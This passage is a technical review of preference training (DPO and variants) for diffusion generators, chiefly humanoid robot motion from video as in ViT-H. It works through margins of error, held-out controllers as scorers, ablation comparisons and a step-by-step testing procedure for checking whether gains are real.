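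**Original data.** Examples from the original training set usually match their inputs, so a supervised term on them protects both quality and faithfulness. Outsiders rarely have that data for large image models. A robotics team often does, but recordings of human motion don't reflect a robot's limits. After Yue and colleagues fine-tuned their generator on AMASS, a collection of such recordings, its motions became harder for a robot to follow. Recordings that a controller has followed successfully would be safer to train on.

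A **faithfulness score** is the only remedy in the table that changes which outputs win. If the scorer is good enough to detect a missing turn, the team can also discard the walk-only motions before forming pairs. The simulator then compares only complete motions, which removes the bias from the labels. The team can avoid rating outputs for faithfulness by using pairs that keep the output fixed and compare two inputs, as PhysHPO does with original and edited captions. These pairs directly train the second part of the Bayes formula.

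**Limits on the loser.** DPO-Shift multiplies the loser's log-ratio by a constant $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(c,x^w) - f\,h_\theta(c,x^l)]\big)\big].$$

With $f = 0.9$, the two models in the first table no longer tie. Model A has a loss of 0.059 and model B 0.075. Yang and colleagues prove that after one step, the winner's log-probability is higher than under DPO by an amount proportional to $1 - f$, provided that the gradients are similar on average. The gap between winner and loser is usually smaller, however, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. They tested this on language models. For diffusion, Fu and colleagues tried a similar idea, holding the loser's weight constant, and got roughly two thirds of the adaptive version's improvement in two preference scores.

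Other limits act only when something has gone wrong. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* adds a penalty when the model does worse than the reference on the winning video. This penalty would apply to model B but not to model A. *PrefPI* (2026), which steers policies towards behaviour outside their training data, caps the loser's contribution in its Diffusion-DPO baseline and penalises any increase beyond the cap. It also clips large gradients and averages the weights over recent updates. Together, these changes made iterated training much more stable.

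A team can also filter out similar pairs before training. This worked for Razin and colleagues, but in physical data a nearly identical pair may be the most informative one, because it isolates the fault. Setting a minimum score difference doesn't identify similar pairs, since two almost identical motions can have very different scores if one ends in a fall. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the similar pairs but take no DPO gradient from them. They make small random changes to the model, check whether each one makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and combine the results into an update. This needs many evaluations per update, and their experiments cover only language models.

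Training only part of the generator restricts what can change, but does not guarantee that it will avoid drift or loss of quality. *DSO* trained only a small adapter, and the generator still produced flat bases after too many steps. Freezing the layers that process the text might preserve how the model interprets it, but the trainable layers could still learn to ignore the frozen layers' output.

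Guidance at sampling sets the strength of the preference after training, so a user could choose between feasibility and faithfulness for each request. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, SDXL's scores improved as the sampler added more of the difference between the trained model's prediction and the reference model's, up to about six times that difference. Beyond that, scores fell, though less for models trained for less time.

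The same paper used guidance to repair the SPO model. Using separate networks for winning and losing images raised SPO's win rate on CLIP from 33.3 to 53.8 percent, while its win rate on HPSv3 stayed at about 96 percent. Those networks were trained on the same preference data as SPO, so the repair needed no new human choices. To avoid running three networks for every image, the researchers also trained a single network to reproduce the combined prediction. It still scored better than the models it was compared with.

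## Testing whether the improvement is real

A higher score after DPO can mean that the outputs improved, that the model learned to exploit the scorer, or that it now ignores part of its input. He, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-H*, tested their trained model with three tracking controllers not used in its training, so their work is a good case for distinguishing these explanations.

ViT-H turns an ordinary video of a person into motion for a Unitree G1 robot. Earlier systems reconstruct the person's movement in 3D and then convert it to the robot's proportions, whereas ViT-H uses a diffusion model to generate the robot's joint angles directly from the video. An offline version generates the whole motion at once. An online version adds five frames at a time as the video comes in, so a person can control the robot by moving in front of a camera.

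### Scores from two controllers

For each training video, the generator produced 128 candidate motions, and each was tested in simulation with two controllers. The first, which also runs on the real robot, has no information about how far the robot has strayed from its intended place in the room. If the robot ends up in the wrong place, the cause may be a bad motion or the controller's own drift. The second controller, which He and colleagues call privileged, receives this offset and can correct for it.

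Each candidate gets three scores:

- **Local pose:** how closely the robot's own controller reproduced the generated poses.
- **Global motion:** how closely the privileged controller reproduced the poses together with the body's position and orientation.
- **Completion:** 1 if both controllers finished the motion, and 0 otherwise. A run fails if the height of the body, a hand or a foot is ever off by more than 25 centimetres, or if the body's orientation is off by more than 1 radian (57 degrees).

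Write $r_k^{(i)}$ for candidate $i$'s score number $k$, and $\delta_k$ for the margin on that score. Candidate $i$ can beat candidate $j$ only if both controllers complete $i$ and

$$r_k^{(i)} - r_k^{(j)} \ge \delta_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Training uses the qualifying pair with the largest weighted gap. Completion has a weight of 10 and every other score has a weight of 1. There are at most five other scores, each between 0 and 1, so a pair in which the losing motion failed always outranks a pair in which both motions succeeded.

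This is PhysMoDPO's dominance rule with margins, except that it accepts ties. The margin on completion is always zero. For internet videos the other margins are zero too, which keeps as many videos as possible. For videos with a known 3D motion, which are more plentiful, He and colleagues raised these other margins until the two sources supplied roughly equal numbers of videos.

For the internet videos, none of the scores compares the generated motion with the video, so a dance with lower kicks than the original could beat a faithful one because it is easier to perform. Where the true motion is known, three more scores compare the generated and executed motions with it, and only these scores directly protect the labels against conditioning drift.

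Labelling the internet set requires about 2 million simulation runs, because each of its 8,000 videos has 128 candidates and each candidate is run with two controllers. The videos total 16.7 hours, so the runs add up to as much as 4,300 hours of simulated movement.

### Success rates and pose accuracy

The table shows results before and after this training. EMDB and RICH are datasets with known 3D motion. Pose error is the average distance between the predicted joints and the true ones, after each predicted pose is shifted, rotated and scaled to fit the true pose as closely as possible.

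| | Offline, before | Offline, after | Online, before | Online, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, internet videos | 74.8% | 80.0% | 49.6% | 63.8% |
| Success, EMDB | 89.5% | 90.2% | 76.9% | 88.5% |
| Success, RICH | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 98.2% |
| Pose error as generated, EMDB | 34.0 mm | 34.3 mm | 36.6 mm | 36.8 mm |
| Pose error as generated, RICH | 28.5 mm | 29.4 mm | 34.5 mm | 36.1 mm |
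| Pose error as executed, EMDB | 40.0 mm | 39.7 mm | 41.3 mm | 40.7 mm |
| Pose error as executed, RICH | 34.3 mm | 34.6 mm | 40.9 mm | 40.0 mm |

The true motions, converted to the robot's body, succeeded 91 percent of the time on EMDB and 100 percent on RICH, which left little room for the offline generator to improve on either dataset. The generated poses moved slightly further from the truth, by 0.9 millimetres offline and 1.6 online on RICH. The executed poses changed by less than a millimetre, mostly for the better. These small changes are good evidence against serious drift on these two datasets.

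There is less evidence for the internet videos, which include gymnastics and martial arts and where simplifying the motion would help most. These videos have no ground truth, so the only measure of faithfulness is a study in which 20 people chose which of two motions better transferred the person's movement to the robot. Participants preferred the trained offline generator to the untrained one in 58.7 percent of trials. All the published percentages match multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 votes per comparison and a margin of error of about 11 points. The study therefore gives no sign of drift, but it doesn't establish an improvement.

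He and colleagues also varied the training and measured success on the internet videos. With scores from the robot's own controller alone, success rose to 75.8 percent offline and 61.5 percent online. Adding the privileged controller raised it to 80.0 and 63.8 percent. Most of the offline gain came with the privileged controller, although the test used only the robot's own. Success was highest with half as many videos from the original training set as internet videos, and adding more of the original videos lowered it. Updating the last 8 of the generator's 16 layers worked better than updating fewer layers or all of them. The data-mix test measured only whether the robot could follow the motions, so it doesn't show how many videos with known motion a team needs to prevent drift.

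### How certain is a gain of 5.2 points?

The internet test set has 282 clips. If the runs before and after training were independent, with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ clips, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The offline generator's estimated gain is 5.2 ± 6.9 points, so the true gain could be zero. The online generator's is 14.2 ± 8.1 points, which is clearly above zero.

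This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both generators faced the same clips and a hard clip is hard for both. With paired results, the margin depends on how many clips changed from failure to success ($b$) and from success to failure ($c$):

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\,\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

A gain of 5.2 points is a net change of about 15 clips. If 15 clips improved and none got worse, the margin is 2.6 points. With 35 improved and 20 worse it is 5.1 points, and with 55 and 40 it is 6.7. The offline gain is therefore distinguishable from zero only if no more than about 20 clips got worse. The paper doesn't publish these counts, but they cost nothing to collect. (Some of its success rates are not whole numbers of clips out of 282, so He and colleagues may have averaged several runs, which would narrow the margin somewhat.)

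Both formulas account only for variation due to the choice of test clips. A second training run with a different random seed might do better or worse, and measuring that variation requires repeated training runs, as in the FlowPRO experiments.

Choosing settings by their results on the test clips biases the reported success rate upward. A success rate near 80 percent on 282 clips has a standard error of 2.4 points. If a team tries five equally good settings and their errors are independent, the best one will look 2.8 points better than it is, on average. The bias is smaller when all settings are tested on the same clips. The ViT-H paper mentions no separate validation clips, so if the tests of data mix and layers determined the final settings, its 80.0 percent success rate is a little optimistic.

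A team that expects a gain of this size should plan for a larger test set. With independent samples, about 1,000 clips give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 74.8 to 80.0 percent.

### Held-out scorers

The success rates above come from a controller that also helped to choose the training pairs, so the generator could have raised them by adapting to that controller. He and colleagues therefore tested the motions for the internet clips with three other general-purpose controllers. Success rose and tracking error fell with all three, for both the offline and the online generator. This is strong evidence that the generator did more than adapt to one controller. The six comparisons are not fully independent, though, because all three controllers performed motions from the same two generators on the same clips.

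The controllers also have a lot in common. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describe two of them. Both research groups trained their controllers by reinforcement learning in the simulator IsaacLab and evaluated them in MuJoCo, which He and colleagues also used to evaluate their own controller. Both controllers output target joint angles, which a simple feedback rule turns into motor torques, and their training data overlap.

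Suppose the simulated motors deliver full torque at any speed, while the real ones weaken as they turn faster. All three controllers could then complete a fast kick in simulation that the real robot can't perform, and preference training wouldn't steer the model away from it. Developers reduce this risk by varying the simulator during training, but this covers only the properties they think to vary. Chen and colleagues, for example, varied friction, body mass, motor response and delay, and pushed the robot at random.

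A separate test is to keep the same controller and change the simulator. In *GLoRI* (2026), a controller trained in Isaac Gym completed 93.9 percent of unfamiliar motions in MuJoCo without further training. With a controller that transfers this well, a team can run the same generated motions in both simulators and check whether the gains shrink in one of them, as DSO's did in Isaac Gym.

For images and video, the held-out scorer is usually another learned model. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) used DPO to train image generators on pairs chosen by VILA, which rates visual appeal. Their VQAscore results, which measure how well an image matches its text, dropped significantly. But in the same experiments, training on one scorer could also raise the score from another only because both reward attractive images.

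A drop in the held-out score is therefore a clear warning, but a rise means little if the training and held-out scorers reward the same things. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024), which uses a method other than DPO, addresses this by testing on a scorer that should not automatically improve with the training score. For a robot, that suggests using a held-out controller that differs from the training one in design, training data and, if possible, simulator.

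### Separating DPO from the rest of the training

He et al. compare the generator before and after post-training, but this does not isolate the effect of the preference pairs, because the loss also includes a supervised term on the winners. The supervised term has a weight of 2, while the DPO term has a weight of 0.05 and β = 10. If the supervised term uses the same denoising error, its gradient with respect to the winner's error is 2 at the start of post-training, compared with 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 from DPO.

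In PhysMoDPO's notation, this is a λ/β ratio of 4. At a ratio of 2, PhysMoDPO's results were already close to those from training on winners alone. The two generators differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but copying the best of 128 candidates may well account for much of ViT-H's gain. He et al. publish no run with the supervised term alone.

The offline generator originally trained on four-second sequences. Post-training also removed this limit, and its internet videos average 7.5 seconds. The test clips average 8.3 seconds, so some of the offline generator's gain may come from training on longer motions.

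Three comparisons would separate these explanations:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning on the same winners**, with the same number of updates. Whatever DPO adds beyond this is the value of the losing samples.
2. **A well-trained baseline**, which here means the original generator after more ordinary training on long sequences. PhysMoDPO's gains shrank against a better-trained baseline.
3. **The original generator with several attempts.** If the application allows it, the team can generate a few motions, simulate them and keep the best, much as NeurRAFT filters its candidate paths.

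Each comparison needs its own tuning. A supervised run that inherits the learning rate chosen for DPO may do badly for that reason alone.

### A test procedure

The table lists the tests in a workable order, with the robot last because it is slow and can break.

| Test | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score the executed result | Motions that look right but that the controller can't follow | Exploitation of that controller |
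| Use a held-out controller or judge | Exploitation of one scorer | Flaws and omissions that the scorers share |
| Use a second simulator | Dependence on one simulator's contacts or motors | Simplifications that both simulators make |
| Measure faithfulness to the input | Conditioning drift | Details outside the measure |
| Measure diversity | Collapse onto a few outputs | Outputs that vary but share a fault |
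| Compare with fine-tuning on the same winners | Credit to DPO for what copying achieves | Errors in the labels, which affect both models |
| Compare with a well-trained baseline | Gains that ordinary training would also give | Exploitation |
| Plot all measures over training | Training for too long | Faults that no measure covers |
| Inspect the highest-scoring samples | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Rare faults, and invisible ones such as excessive torque |
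| Run on hardware | Errors in the simulator | Failures too rare to appear in a few runs |

Average tracking error can mislead when the success rate changes. Suppose the old model completes 70 of 100 clips with an average error of 40 millimetres. The new model averages 38 millimetres on those 70 clips and also completes 10 harder ones, with an average error of 80 millimetres. Its average over all completed clips is 43 millimetres, so it looks less accurate even though it had a lower average error on the original 70 clips and completed 10 more. A fair comparison uses only the clips that both models completed, with success rates reported separately.

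**Diversity.** A simple measure starts with a feature vector of length 1 for each output, $z$, from a network that places similar outputs close together. The average cosine distance between two independent outputs for the same input is

$$1 - \big\|\mathbb{E}[z]\big\|^2,$$

which is zero if every output has the same features. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, used this measure on image generators that they trained with rewards and not with DPO. At the same reward, their models' diversity was up to 29 percent higher than that of models with a standard KL penalty. They also saw a held-out score rise while diversity roughly halved, and for that reason they don't use held-out rewards to measure exploitation.

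The right amount of diversity depends on the input. A video fixes most of the motion, so ViT-H's outputs for it should be similar, whereas the prompt "a person dances" specifies almost none of the motion. Losing diversity also makes another round of DPO harder, because near-identical candidates give few useful preference pairs.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) plots the held-out score against the training score instead of against time, so that fast and slow methods can be compared. Over-optimisation appears as a curve that falls or barely rises.

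The plot should also include faithfulness and diversity, since the damage may appear only in those measures, as it did in DSO's longest DRO run. The team should use validation inputs to choose the stopping point and run the test inputs once, at the end.

The highest-scoring samples are the most useful to inspect, because exploitation concentrates there. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that several methods that follow the gradient of a reward model produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. If 5 percent of the top samples have a visible fault, inspecting 60 of them gives a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Smaller steps or lower kicks are hard to notice in isolation, so it helps to view each sample beside the original model's output for the same input and starting noise.

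*RoboDreamer* (2026) describes the standard sequence for humanoid controllers: researchers train in IsaacLab, transfer to MuJoCo without further training, and finish on a physical G1. Results on the physical robot can contradict those from simulation. Chen and colleagues' controller contains many small sub-networks, only a few of which are active at a time. When the robot's sensor readings helped select them, performance fell severely between simulation and the real robot, so the researchers had to base the selection on the intended motion alone.

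He and colleagues show a real G1 following ViT-H's motions, but this demonstration, like PhysMoDPO's robot tests and DSO's 3D prints, has no reported success rate. Measuring a useful rate requires choosing motions at random before anyone has watched them and running the old and new models' motions in mixed order, so that a warm motor or a worn battery affects both equally. Motions that are too dangerous to try should count as failures. Even then, 20 runs without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 14 percent. When robot time is short, the most informative clips are those on which the two models had different outcomes in simulation, because they test whether what improved in simulation also improves on the robot.
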